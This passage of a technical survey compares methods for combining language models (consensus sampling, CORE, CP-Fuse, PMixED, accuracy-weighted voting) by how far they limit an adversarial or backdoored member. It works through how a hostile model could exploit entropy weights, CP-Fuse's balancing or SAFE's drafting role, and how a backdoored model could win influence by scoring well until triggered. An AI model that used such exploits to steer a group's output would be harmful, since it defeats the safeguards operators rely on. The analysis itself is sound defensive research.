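TV(q*, mixture) ≤ 1 − Z

A round returns each output with at most the probability the mixture gives it. Summed over all outputs, the shortfall is 1 − Z, the chance that the round fails. Rescaling to q* can only raise the returned probabilities, so q* is within 1 − Z of the mixture in total variation distance. If nine rounds in ten succeed, that distance is at most 0.1. An operator can estimate the bound from the share of rounds that fail.

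The other measure is the probability that the answer is correct. The two measures can give conflicting results, since a rule may move the output away from the models' average and towards the right answer.

### One specialist among three models

In an example with three honest models and s = 2, a specialist gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and two generalists give it 0.2 each. The mixture returns the correct answer 43% of the time.

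The probability q* gives the correct answer depends on whether the generalists make the same mistake. Suppose there is only one wrong answer, so the specialist gives it 0.1 and the generalists give it 0.8 each. The two smallest probabilities average 0.2 for the correct answer and 0.45 for the wrong one, so Z is 0.65 and q* gives the correct answer 0.2/0.65, or 31%. Now suppose each generalist puts its 0.8 on a different wrong answer and the specialist gives each of these 0.05. The two smallest probabilities then average 0.025 for each wrong answer, and the correct answer's share rises to 80%.

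| Rule | Correct, generalists share a mistake | Correct, generalists make different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Median, rescaled | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| q*, s = 2 | 30.8% | 80.0% |
| q*, s = 1 (minimum) | 66.7% | 100% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling, s = 2, 3 rounds | 32.6% | 74.6% |

(Shares of the answers returned.)

Consensus sampling therefore reduces accuracy mainly when the other models agree on a mistake. When they make different mistakes, it abstains more often instead, because all three rounds fail 42% of the time, compared with 4% when they make the same one.

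The minimum does surprisingly well because the specialist can veto an answer. The specialist gives the shared wrong answer a probability of only 0.1, less than the 0.2 the generalists give the correct one. An adversarial model could veto every correct answer the same way, and even in this setup the minimum abstains in 34% of three-round runs.

The trace phase favours the specialist. With n − s = 1, the support score in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* is the highest single probability, which is 0.9 for the correct answer and 0.8 for the shared wrong one. The higher score barely helps, because all three rounds rarely fail and the shortlist has only two places. Wrong candidates take those places first, since the wrong answer's acceptance probability is 0.79 and the correct answer's is 0.46. The specialist does better with fewer rounds, and Reliable Consensus Sampling is correct 37.9%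 of the time with two rounds and 43.3% with one. The one-round figure equals the mixture's because the algorithm then returns its only candidate, accepted or not.

### A lone expert and a lone attacker

A rule that uses only the probabilities can't distinguish a lone expert from a lone attacker. It can only set how much one dissenter counts. Suppose the specialist raises its probability for the answer from 0.2 to 1, while the generalists stay at 0.2 and put their remaining 0.8 on the same alternative. The answer's probability then rises from 20% to 46.7% in the mixture, but only to 33.3% in q*. Consensus sampling halves the dissenter's effect in this case, whether the dissenter is an expert or an attacker.

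Determining whether a model disagrees because it lacks knowledge takes outside information, such as what each model could know. In Kostka and Chudziak's framework, the designer supplies this information by listing which possibilities each model can distinguish. In one of their simulated scenarios, three models assess a new technology, and one has training data too old for it to distinguish recent confirmation from recent evidence of side effects. After 30 iterations, this model almost exactly matched the part of the group's target it could represent, but its distance from the full target was about a thousand times larger than its distance from that part. The difference showed that the model disagreed because it lacked knowledge.

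That could tell an operator when to defer to a better-informed model. However, the designer has to get the list right, and the scenarios include no hostile model. The group's target also moves towards a plain average of the models' beliefs, so an attacker would shift the target much as it shifts a mixture.

### What a median wastes

In statistics, protecting an estimate against bad data makes it less precise when the data are good. Statisticians measure this loss by efficiency, the variance of the best available estimate divided by the variance of the estimate used. For a large number n of values drawn from a normal distribution, the mean has variance v/n and the median has variance of about πv/(2n), where v is the variance of a single value. The median's efficiency is therefore about 2/π, or 64%, so a median of 100 good measurements is about as precise as a mean of 64.

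A trimmed mean, which drops the same number of values from each end and averages the rest, is a compromise. For five normally distributed values:

| Summary | Bad values it tolerates | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 100% |
| Average of the middle three | 1 | 88% |
| Median | 2 | 70% |

The middle column corresponds to the breakdown point. The loss of accuracy also depends on how the data are distributed. When extreme values are common even without an attacker, the median can be more accurate than the mean. For large samples from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, the median is twice as efficient as the mean.

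These figures apply only loosely to groups of models, because they are based on the assumption that each value is the truth plus random error. Consensus sampling also trims only the largest probabilities, so its average is too low for every output to which the models assign different probabilities. Rescaling corrects this only if the models' probabilities differ to the same degree for every output.

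For example, suppose three honest models each give one answer a probability of 0.3, give a second answer 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively, and give a third answer the rest. The mixture gives the first two answers 0.3 each. With s = 2, q* gives the first 0.375 and the second 0.25, solely because the models agree about the first. This change helps if disagreement usually signals a mistake, and hurts if it usually signals that one model has information the others lack.

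### What forecasters have learned about trimming

Forecasting researchers have studied the same choice for decades. They call the mixture a linear opinion pool and judge it largely by its calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability happen.

Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, start from the known problem that a linear pool becomes underconfident as the forecasters' views diverge. This happens because the pool's variance equals the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. If each forecaster's inflation forecast has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the means of those forecasts also have a standard deviation of 1 point, the pool has a standard deviation of 1.41 points.

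Their remedy, exterior trimming, removes the forecasts with the lowest and highest centres, which narrows the pool. When the forecasters are instead overconfident and think alike, the pool is too narrow, and they recommend interior trimming, which removes the moderate forecasts and widens the pool. They found that trimmed pools can outperform the linear pool on data from the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters.

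Trimming can improve a combination of honest forecasts, but only if the trim suits the group. In *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts*, Grushka-Cockayne, Jose and Lichtendahl (2017) model forecasters who have fitted their methods too closely to past data and are too sure of the results. The mean forecast's prediction intervals then contain the outcome too often, and the median forecast's intervals too rarely. Grushka-Cockayne and her colleagues recommend a trimmed average, and consider random forests, which combine hundreds of overfit decision trees, an ideal setting for it.

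Consensus sampling produces a much narrower combined forecast than averaging does. Take two forecasters with bell-shaped forecasts of standard deviation 1, centred two points apart. The mixture has a standard deviation of 1.41, the geometric average 1 and the minimum 0.69, which is narrower than either forecast. If the forecasters' errors were independent, the correct figure would be 0.71, so the minimum would be about right. If their errors were correlated, as is likely for language models with similar training data, the minimum would be too narrow.

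A similar effect appears in yes-or-no questions. If three models give "yes" probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the mixture gives 0.7 and q* with s = 2 gives 0.72. When the models' probabilities lie evenly around their average, q* always moves that average away from 0.5.

Forecasters often want to push averaged probabilities away from 0.5. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why these averages end up too close to 0.5. The first reason is that probabilities are bounded by 0 and 1. Suppose the right probability is 0.95, and errors of equal size on the log-odds scale lead three forecasters to give 0.78, 0.95 and 0.99. The mean is 0.91, because the error lowers one forecast more than it raises the other. The median is still 0.95, so it avoids this problem.

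The second reason, which also affects the median, is that forecasters hedge when they know they hold only part of the evidence. Suppose three forecasters start from even odds, and each sees a different, independent clue that raises the odds to 4 to 1. Each reports 0.8, so the mean and the median are both 0.8. Together, the clues justify odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.985. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* extends the criticism of inefficiency to every kind of mean, including trimmed and geometric ones. The criticism also applies to q* on yes-or-no questions. In this example, q* is 0.8 because the models agree exactly.

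### Which combining rules answer best?

The most direct evidence on language models comes from Chan and colleagues, who tested four of their combining functions, which they call f-ensembles: the minimum, the product (a geometric average), the mixture and the maximum. Each function minimises a different measure of disagreement with the models. The minimum keeps the largest ratio of the group's probability for a text to any model's probability for it as low as possible. Kalai and colleagues reached the same rule for s = 1 by asking how to limit an attacker.

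Sampling from these distributions is hard because their rescaling constants involve every possible text. Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, a method that grows several partial texts side by side:

1. Start with M empty texts of equal weight.
2. Extend each text by one symbol, drawn according to the combined probabilities for the next step.
3. Multiply the text's weight by a factor that corrects for the difference between the step-by-step probabilities and the whole-text score.
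4. If a few texts hold most of the weight, redraw the set in proportion to the weights, which duplicates promising texts and drops poor ones.
5. When every text has ended, draw one according to the weights.

As M grows, the result approaches the exact whole-text distribution. The method can also combine models that divide text into different tokens if the symbols are bytes. On a task that required structured data, Llama alone took 0.33 seconds per answer, while this method took 4.62 seconds with ten texts. Working in bytes took 76 to 155 seconds.

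The main comparison combined two prompts for the same model. The table averages the results over Llama, Qwen and Phi. The second column uses whichever prompt worked better for each model.

| Task | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Product | Mixture | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 25.6% | 29.4% | 28.5% | 24.8% | 23.5% |
| Database queries | 42.6% | 44.9% | 44.6% | 41.8% | 40.8% |
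| Structured data (JSON) | 89.9% | 91.2% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics | 57.9% | 61.3% | 62.8% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 69.6% | 68.4% | 67.5% | 65.3% | 64.0% |

The minimum beat the mixture in all 15 combinations of task and model, and beat the better prompt in nine of them. The maximum was last or tied for last in all 15. With two models and s = 1, the trace phase's support score is the same maximum, but it is used there to rank rejected candidates, not to define a distribution.

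Several of these gains are uncertain. Each task had only 100 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little. The gain in school mathematics comes largely from Phi, which got 15.4% right with its better prompt and 33.1% with the product. A true mixture of Phi's two prompts would match their average, 10.4%, but Phi's mixture scored 3.9%, so something other than the combining rule affected Phi's results. Without Phi, the minimum and the product both score below the better prompt in school mathematics.

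Chan and colleagues suggest that combining prompts helps most when both do moderately well on the same question, and little when one succeeds and the other fails. That matches the specialist example, where the group does worse than the specialist alone under most of the rules. Taking the minimum over more prompts raised accuracy further for Llama and Phi but lowered it for Qwen on word sorting and database queries.

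The results are still good evidence that a strict agreement rule need not reduce accuracy when the members are honest and similar. They provide little evidence about groups of separately trained models that rarely produce the same text. Consensus sampling would mostly abstain in such groups. Sequential Monte Carlo always returns an output, so it lacks the protection that abstention provides.

An operator might be able to restore that protection by returning nothing when the average of the final weights is very low. This average is an unbiased estimate of the rescaling constant, which for the minimum is the overlap Z at s = 1. Chan and colleagues use the estimate only to judge the quality of their sampling, and with ten texts it might be too noisy for a safety decision.

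### Token by token or whole text

Many systems avoid the sampling problem by combining the models' probabilities at each token. This takes less compute but produces a different distribution, even when the probabilities are simply averaged.

Suppose two models are asked how high a room is. The first always writes "3 metres" and the second always writes "10 feet", both about right. If the first model has to continue from "10", it still adds "metres", and the second still adds "feet" after "3".

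| Answer | Average of whole texts | Average at each token |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 50% | 25% |
| 10 feet | 50% | 25% |
| 3 feet | 0% | 25% |
| 10 metres | 0% | 25% |

Half of the token-by-token answers are wrong, although neither model ever gives a wrong answer alone. The whole-text average avoids this because it weights each model, at every step, by the probability that the model gave the text so far:

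P(next token | text so far) = Σ pᵢ(text so far) × pᵢ(next token | text so far) / Σ pᵢ(text so far)

The second model would never have written "3", so it has no influence on the tokens that follow. Averaging at each token instead gives both models equal weight throughout.

For the minimum and the product, sampling closer to the whole-text distribution seems to improve accuracy. With Phi on word sorting, moving from token-by-token combination to sequential Monte Carlo raised accuracy from 26.6% to 29.0% for the minimum and from 26.2% to 28.5% for the product. Accuracy for the maximum hardly changed, at 26.0% and 26.1%. The margins of error on the minimum's two figures overlap, but the pattern fits the broader finding that better approximations were mostly associated with higher accuracy for the minimum and the product, but not for the mixture or the maximum.

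### Choosing the top-scoring candidate

The trace phase also departs from the models' distributions by taking the highest-scoring candidate instead of drawing one at random. In the specialist example with a shared mistake, two-thirds of rejected candidates are correct. If two rounds fail and the group picks one of the two candidates at random, it is right two-thirds of the time. The trace phase returns the correct answer if either candidate is correct, which happens eight times in nine.

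For long texts, picking the most probable candidate favours text that is too predictable. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives about 120 heads in 200 tosses, but the most probable sequence is 200 heads in a row. Drawing ten sequences and keeping the most probable one gives about 131 heads on average. Similarly, the most probable of ten essays uses the most likely next word more often than the model normally does.

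This counts as a loss in total variation, but it can make answers more accurate. For school mathematics, Chan and colleagues had to lower the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, to roughly match the models' usual accuracy. Lowering the temperature helps when the models' most likely answer is usually right. The trace phase depends on a narrower condition, that the most confident models are right. If the specialist in the example were confidently wrong, choosing between two candidates in the same way would raise the share of wrong answers from two-thirds to eight-ninths.

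## What other ways of weighting limit a model's influence?

Consensus sampling and the trace phase use only the sorted probabilities for each candidate. Operators often have other information, such as how far the models agreed earlier in the same text, which model they trust, or which model was most accurate in tests. Several methods turn this information into weights. Most of them combine the models at each token, so they avoid the tiny overlaps that make consensus sampling abstain on long texts. Few of these methods have a comparable guarantee against an attacker.

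### Weighting by agreement

CORE, a method that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, reduces the weight of tokens and models that depart from the group's average. The operator picks one main model and treats the others as assistants. At each token, CORE works as follows:

1. Convert each assistant's probabilities to the main model's tokens, since models divide text differently.
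2. Average all the models' probabilities to get a reference, p*.
3. For each assistant i and token v, calculate a token factor tᵢ(v) = exp(−|pᵢ(v) − p*(v)| / 0.5).
4. Give each model a weight w proportional to the sum of its token factors divided by the entropy of its distribution. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and is zero for a model that is certain.
5. Combine the models:

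p(v) = w_main × p_main(v) + Σ wᵢ × tᵢ(v) × pᵢ(v)

The token factor mainly corrects errors in step 1. In one example, two models had jointly written "epineph", and the assistant gave the next token "rine" a high probability. The conversion wrongly mapped "rine" to a token that starts a new word, so plain averaging produced "epineph rine". No other model gave the new-word token much probability, so CORE reduced that token's weight and the group wrote "epinephrine".

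Zeng and colleagues added CORE to four existing ways of averaging models. On each of six benchmarks, they used the best two or three of five small open models. The benchmarks covered school mathematics, everyday physics, dialogue summaries, two sets of factual questions and an exam. The table gives average scores.

| Averaging method | Two models, plain | Two models, CORE | Three models, plain | Three models, CORE |
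|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinED | 61.62 | 64.64 | 59.11 | 65.51 |
| UniTE | 63.78 | 65.09 | 63.00 | 65.72 |
| EVA | 65.36 | 65.65 | 65.24 | 65.75 |
| GaC | 64.40 | 65.04 | 64.22 | 65.80 |

CORE lowered the score in only three of the 48 comparisons, all with EVA. But much of its gain only recovers points that plain averaging had lost. Using the best single model on each benchmark would give an average of 65.33. CORE with three models beats that by 0.2 to 0.5 points, but with two models it scores lower under three of the four methods. The experiments used the same scores to decide which models to combine, so the best model was already known, though an operator in practice might not know it.

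The tests with corrupted inputs are more impressive. When Zeng and colleagues scrambled up to 20% of the token conversions, the plain methods lost 4.25 points on average and CORE lost 0.38. When they added random noise to the probabilities, the plain methods lost 2.60 points and CORE lost 0.49. When they paired the best model with the worst one, CORE raised the scores of the three most affected averaging methods by an average of 9.42 points on one set of factual questions and 5.66 on the other. CORE requires access to the token probabilities but no extra model calls.

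All of these corruptions were accidental. Models corrupted by random noise rarely favour the same wrong token, but colluding models can do so every time.

### When one model is right, or several are wrong together

Suppose five models are each certain of either A or U, and the token factor applies to all five. Applying the factor to every model shows its effect most clearly, though Zeng and colleagues found that this scored lower than exempting the main model.

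| Models that return U | U's share, plain average | U's share, with token factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 7% |
| 2 | 40% | 31% |
| 3 | 60% | 69% |

A lone dissenter loses about two-thirds of its influence, whether U is a planted answer or the correct one. Two models that agree lose less than a quarter, because their own probabilities are part of the average used as the reference. Three models that agree gain influence. If the group always returns the most probable token, the factors don't change the result, because U loses with two models and wins with three, with or without them.

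The model weights in step 4 are easier to exploit. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, nearly every token has a factor close to 1 for every model, so the sums can differ by at most 4 out of 32,000. Taken as published, the formula therefore sets the weights almost entirely by entropy. A model that gives one token 99% and another 1% gets about 12 times the weight of a model split evenly between two tokens. Zeng and colleagues found that correct answers had lower entropy on average, and that removing the entropy term lowered performance by 0.27 to 1.28 points. But an adversarial model can report any level of confidence, so it can raise its own weight by reporting high confidence.

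CORE limits this by giving the main model at least half the weight. In the five-model example, suppose models 4 and 5 give U 99% and split the rest between A and B, and each output is a single token. If model 1 is the main model and the assistants share the other half in proportion to their weights, U's share is 21%, about half its share in the mixture. If model 4 is the main model, U's share is 89%. The protection therefore depends on choosing a safe main model, which the operator of a model group may not be able to do.

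Agreement between models can also determine where to combine them. Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025), in *When to Ensemble*, found that averaging two models at every token with UniTE lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, to 59.6%, compared with 72.4% and 74.8% for the models alone. In their method, SAFE, one model drafts five tokens at a time and the others check them. SAFE averages the models' probabilities only where the checking models don't sufficiently support the draft and all models divide the preceding text at the same point. This raised accuracy to 77.6%.

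However, SAFE gives the drafting model a lot of power. When the models split the preceding text into tokens differently, the next drafted token is kept even if all the other models would reject it. An adversarial drafter could choose its words to cause this.

### Rebalancing two models as a text grows

*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) introduces CP-Fuse, which weights two models based on the text they have already written. As in the copyright work by Vyas and colleagues, only one of the two models was trained on any given protected work. A model that has memorised a passage gives each successive word a high probability, so its probability for the whole text so far becomes much higher than the other model's. CP-Fuse tracks this gap and shifts weight towards the model with the lower probability.

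At each token it forms a geometric average with adjustable weights:

log p(v) = a × log p₁(v) + b × log p₂(v) + c

The weights a and b can't be negative, and c makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting both weights to 1/2 gives the ordinary geometric average. CP-Fuse instead searches for the weights that minimise the larger of two quantities, one for each model i:

KL(p ‖ pᵢ) + log [P(text so far) / Pᵢ(text so far)]

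The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(v) log [p(v)/pᵢ(v)], which measures how far the next-token distribution departs from model i's. The second term measures how far the text has already departed, where P is the group's probability for the text and Pᵢ is model i's.

Abad and colleagues prove that CP-Fuse has a "balancing property". If model 1 gives the text so far a higher probability than model 2 does, CP-Fuse either draws the next token from model 2 alone or makes the expected log-probability of the text, including that token, equal under both models.

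For example, suppose there are two possible next words at each step, and model 1 has memorised a passage and gives the memorised word a probability of 0.99, while model 2 gives it 0.01. The ordinary geometric average gives the memorised word 0.5 at each step. CP-Fuse also starts at 0.5, but if it picks the memorised word, the text becomes 99 times as likely under model 1 as under model 2. CP-Fuse switches to model 2 alone once this ratio exceeds about 90 here, so the next memorised word has a probability of 0.01. The ordinary average would reproduce ten memorised words in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with about once in 2 × 10¹⁸ for CP-Fuse.

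Abad and colleagues tested this by training pairs of models on 3,000 examples each, for 50 passes, so that the models memorised the examples. The table gives the average length, in characters, of exact copies in the worst 5% of cases. Each range covers the two halves of the training data.

| Text | Memorising models | Ordinary geometric average | CP-Fuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 1,394–1,470 | 273–285 | 68–70 |
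| Abstracts of mathematics papers | 1,398–1,571 | 163–342 | 49–56 |
| Stories | 1,142–1,316 | 31–37 | 26–28 |

CP-Fuse barely reduced quality. It solved 47% of the problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, compared with 42% and 43% for the two models alone. It was within a percentage point of them on two other programming tests, and its stories were just as fluent. However, it has to run both models and search for new weights at every token. Copied passages also stayed short when Abad and colleagues prompted the combined models with long openings from memorised stories.

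The CP-Fuse experiments did not include a hostile model. Because CP-Fuse favours the model that has given the text so far a lower probability, a model can gain control by giving a low probability to everything except the text it wants. For example, model 2 might have given the text so far a probability a million times lower than model 1 has. If model 2 then gives nearly all its probability to a harmful token that model 1 gives one in 100,000, CP-Fuse samples from model 2 alone and almost certainly returns that token. Each safe word that model 2 rates as very unlikely lets it force a word that model 1 rates as very unlikely. In consensus sampling, by contrast, a model's low probabilities can only block outputs.

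This does not undermine CP-Fuse as a copyright measure, because there is no reason to expect a model that has merely memorised some texts to behave this way. But it means that limiting how much a model dominates a text does not necessarily limit its influence.

### Pulling models towards a trusted reference

If an operator has one model that is safe but weak, the problem becomes much easier. The operator only needs to limit how far the other models can pull the group's output away from the safe model's.

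Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) took a geometric average with fixed weights in *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*. They trained Llama 2 13B on 300 insulting answers and phrases, then combined it with an untouched 7B version.

| Weight of the poisoned model | Tokens matching the planted text | Accuracy on LogiQA, a reasoning test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.9 | 40.3% |
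| 0.6 | 43.5 | 36.3% |
| 0.4 | 9.9 | 35.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 30.7% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 27.0% |

Most of the planted text disappeared only when the poisoned model's weight fell below half, which also removed about 40% of that model's advantage in reasoning. Fixed weights also don't firmly limit a model's influence. Suppose the trusted model gives an acceptable token nearly all its probability and gives U one in a million. An adversarial model with a weight of 0.4 can raise U's probability to 94% by putting nearly all of its own probability on U and giving the acceptable token 10⁻¹².

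Private prediction, which aims to prevent a model's answers from revealing its training data, puts a firm limit on each model's influence. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, split a private collection of text into n parts and trained a model on each. If removing any one model hardly changes the output, the output reveals little about that model's data. The same limit restricts how much an adversarial model can change the output.

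Their method, PMixED, first mixes each model with a public reference model, p₀:

mixedᵢ(v) = wᵢ × pᵢ(v) + (1 − wᵢ) × p₀(v)

It makes wᵢ as large as possible, up to 1, while keeping the mixed distribution within a distance d of the reference. It then averages the mixed distributions and samples a token. The distance is the Rényi divergence, measured in both directions. At order 3, the setting in their experiments, it is

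D(P ‖ Q) = ½ × log Σ P(v)³ / Q(v)²

Cubing P makes this measure very sensitive to tokens that P makes much more likely than Q does. To ensure that removing one model changes the distribution for a token by at most ε in the same measure, PMixED sets

d = log [1 + n × (e^(2ε) − 1)] / 8

The proof relies on every mixed distribution being within d of the reference, which puts any one of them within 4d of the average of the others. Each also contributes only 1/n of the final average, so a larger group can allow each model's mixed distribution to be further from the reference. With ε = 0.002, d is 0.0025 for five models and 0.035 for 80.

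Suppose the reference gives U one in a million, and one of the 80 models puts everything on U while the other 79 match the reference. Plain averaging would raise U to 1.25%. PMixED raises it to about 1.5 in a million. Even if all 80 models were adversarial, U would reach only about 42 in a million at that token. The guarantee therefore needs no safe majority, but it does need a safe reference. (These figures leave out a step in which PMixED uses only a random subset of the models for each token.)

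Limiting each model's influence also limits how much its training can improve the predictions. Flemings and colleagues used 80 versions of GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token. On Wikipedia text, the public model scored 38.63, PMixED 31.95 and a model trained without privacy 25.11, so PMixED kept about half the benefit of the private data. Privacy loss also adds up from token to token, so the guarantee covers a fixed number of predictions, which was 1,024 in the main tests. Raising that number to 8,192 increased perplexity by 1.6.

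### Later versions of the idea

A follow-up, *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), points out that the limit in PMixED is rather loose. It instead calculates a model's actual effect by comparing the group's distribution with and without that model. An operator could use the same comparison to find which model moves an answer most. *DP-Fusion* (2025) uses mixing to paraphrase a single document. It mixes the next-token distributions that a model gives with and without the sensitive passages.

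*Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no reference. It shows one model many private records and combines the model's predictions at each token, using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The method shifts each set of scores so that the highest equals a constant c, and raises any score below −c to −c. If it averages n sets, a single set can change a token's score by at most 2c/n.

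This clipping also limits each model's power to veto a token in a geometric average. With c = 10 and five models, one model could still multiply or divide a token's weight by e⁴, or about 55. With 100 models, the factor is 1.22.

Amin and colleagues replace the average with a median, so one set of scores has no effect when those near the middle are identical. To make the scores more alike, they first group similar records. Grouping alone, without privacy limits, raised MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles the original collection, from 0.46 to 0.65. The median's privacy guarantee depends on how well the predictions agree, so it weakens in much the same cases as consensus sampling does.

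Copyright methods have also moved towards trusted references. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits how far a strong model can depart from a small one trained on safe data. It monitors their divergence at each token, which tends to indicate when the strong model is entering a memorised passage. Across six pairs of models, it removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the strong and safe models, while keeping nearly the original fluency and factual accuracy. When it paired Llama 3.1 70B with a model of 1.8 billion parameters, generation took 1.1 times as long.

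*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify* (2026) examines an even simpler method, which draws n complete texts from the trusted model and uses any rule to choose one. The group can return a text only if it is among the n drafts, so the group's probability of returning it is at most n times the trusted model's probability of producing it. This holds even if an adversarial model makes the choice. With 64 drafts, the risk is at most 64 times the trusted model's risk. The R-robustness bound has the same form, but here the operator has to know which model is safe. The method never abstains and doesn't need the models' probabilities, but it can't produce anything better than the best of the trusted model's drafts.

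Guarantees of this kind compare the group with a safe model on the same prompt, and this comparison can miss failures. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a system can meet the copyright version and still enable word-for-word copying. A user can extract a work piece by piece with many prompts, or with a single prompt that contains enough of the work's uncopyrightable ideas. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify* cites a 2026 report by Segal and colleagues, who extracted protected text from models with such guarantees and found that the numerical limits can be too loose to be informative.

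### Weights from accuracy and correlation

The methods above mostly try to stop any model from dominating. If some models are known to be more accurate, it can make sense to let them do so. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, study this for questions with a fixed list of K answers. Their Optimal Weight rule gives a model with accuracy x a vote worth

log [(K − 1) × x / (1 − x)]

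The group returns the answer with the highest total. If the models' errors are independent given the correct answer, no other rule using the same information is right more often. A model that does only as well as guessing gets zero weight, and one that does worse gets negative weight.

With two possible answers, accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% give weights of 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. The first three models can together outvote the fourth because their weights add up to 2.64. But if the fourth model's accuracy rises above 93.3%, its weight exceeds that total and it decides every question alone.

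Weighting models by past performance is the right policy when they are all honest, but it is dangerous when one is backdoored. A backdoored model can answer every test question correctly until its trigger appears, and the better it does on the tests, the more influence it has when the attack comes. Consensus sampling ignores past performance, so a good record can't increase a model's influence.

Accuracy is also expensive to measure, because it requires questions with known answers. Inverse Surprising Popularity, the second rule that Ai and colleagues propose, requires only a record of how often the models agree. For each model i and answer s, it calculates

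S(s, i) = average over the other models j, and over the answers a that j did not give, of P(i answers s | j answers a)

One voting rule scores each model i by the probability that it would have given answer s if the other models had answered differently. The rule subtracts the sum of these scores over all models from the number of votes for s, then returns the answer with the largest difference. Each model still has one vote, but the correction favours answers from models that usually vote together.

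In their example, two models are always right and two guess between two answers. A majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 7/8 of the time, because the guessers sometimes both choose the wrong answer and force a tie. In such a tie, each answer has two votes, but the scores total 1.67 for the correct answer and 2.33 for the wrong one. The rule therefore always picks the correct answer.

However, two colluding models that always give the same wrong answer would produce the same correlations as two perfect models, so the rule would return their wrong answer every time. The theory excludes this case by assuming that errors are independent. Ai and colleagues extend it to models with related errors, but no analysis of agreement alone can distinguish groups with identical patterns of agreement.

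They tested both rules on four models from different families, without using the correct answers. For Optimal Weight, they estimated each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the models.

| Test | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight, estimated | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (which of two answers is better) | 72.21% | 73.26% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
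| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 89.32% | 90.01% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| ARMMAN (who will leave a maternal health programme) | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The gains over majority voting were small but consistent, and were largest on MMLU questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer. Majority voting got 17.23% of these right and Optimal Weight got 24.79%. This suggests that accuracy weights can help when weaker models share a mistake, which is when consensus sampling tends to suppress a specialist. Neither rule yet handles open-ended text, and Ai and colleagues don't settle what the optimal weights would be there.

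### How the methods compare

In the table, an upward or downward cap limits that kind of influence by adversarial models. PMixED's caps are much tighter than the mixture's because the operator supplies a trusted model.

| Method | Upward cap | Downward cap | Needs a trusted model | Can abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 1/n per model | 1/n per model | No | No |
| Consensus sampling | Yes, R times the average of the s safest models | Partial: a safe majority that overlaps limits abstention | No, but s models must be safe | Yes |
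| Trace phase | None if f models agree on an output | Yes, if safe models are the majority and the candidate reaches the shortlist | No | No |
| CORE | None proven; penalises outliers | None proven | In effect, the main model | No |
| CP-Fuse | Limits memorised text, but not a hostile model | None | No, but one of the two models must not have seen the work | No |
| Fixed geometric average | None | None | Yes | No |
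| PMixED | Yes, by distance from the reference | Yes, by distance from the reference | Yes | No |
| Choice among n trusted drafts | Yes, n times the trusted model's probability | None | Yes | No |
| Optimal Weight | None; one accurate model can decide alone | None | No, but needs accuracy estimates | No |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | One vote per model, but colluders can gain from the correction | None proven | No, but needs a record of past answers | No |

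## What must be true of the models for any of this to work?

Consensus sampling returns an answer only when the safe models are likely to write the same text. This is often true for short, tightly specified answers, but separately trained models probably overlap very little on long texts.

### How overlap shrinks with length

With two models and s = 1, the rule keeps the smaller of the two probabilities for each text. Suppose the models share 99% of their probability at every token, and each puts the remaining 1% on tokens that the other never uses. A text can pass only if it contains none of those tokens, so the overlap for 500-token texts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Ten rounds would then produce an answer in 6.4% of runs, and reaching 90% would take about 350 rounds.

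This is the worst case for models that share 99% of their probability at each token. Their texts overlap far more if the models use the same words and differ only in how often. Suppose every token is a choice between two words, and one model picks the first word 50% of the time and the other 51%. They still share 99% at each token, but their 500-token texts overlap by 82%, because a text with a few extra uses of one word is almost equally likely under both models.

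The most useful measurements of real models come from two pairs of language models trained by Vyas and colleagues. The bound on how far the combined model can depart from either member averaged 0.228 bits per token for the larger pair (350 million parameters each) and 0.508 bits for the smaller pair (125 million each). These figures correspond to shared probabilities of about 85% and 70% at a typical token. Multiplying the shared probability across tokens, as in the table, gives the lowest overlap the models could have.

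| Shared at each token | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 85.4% (larger pair) | 4% | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 2 × 10³⁴ |

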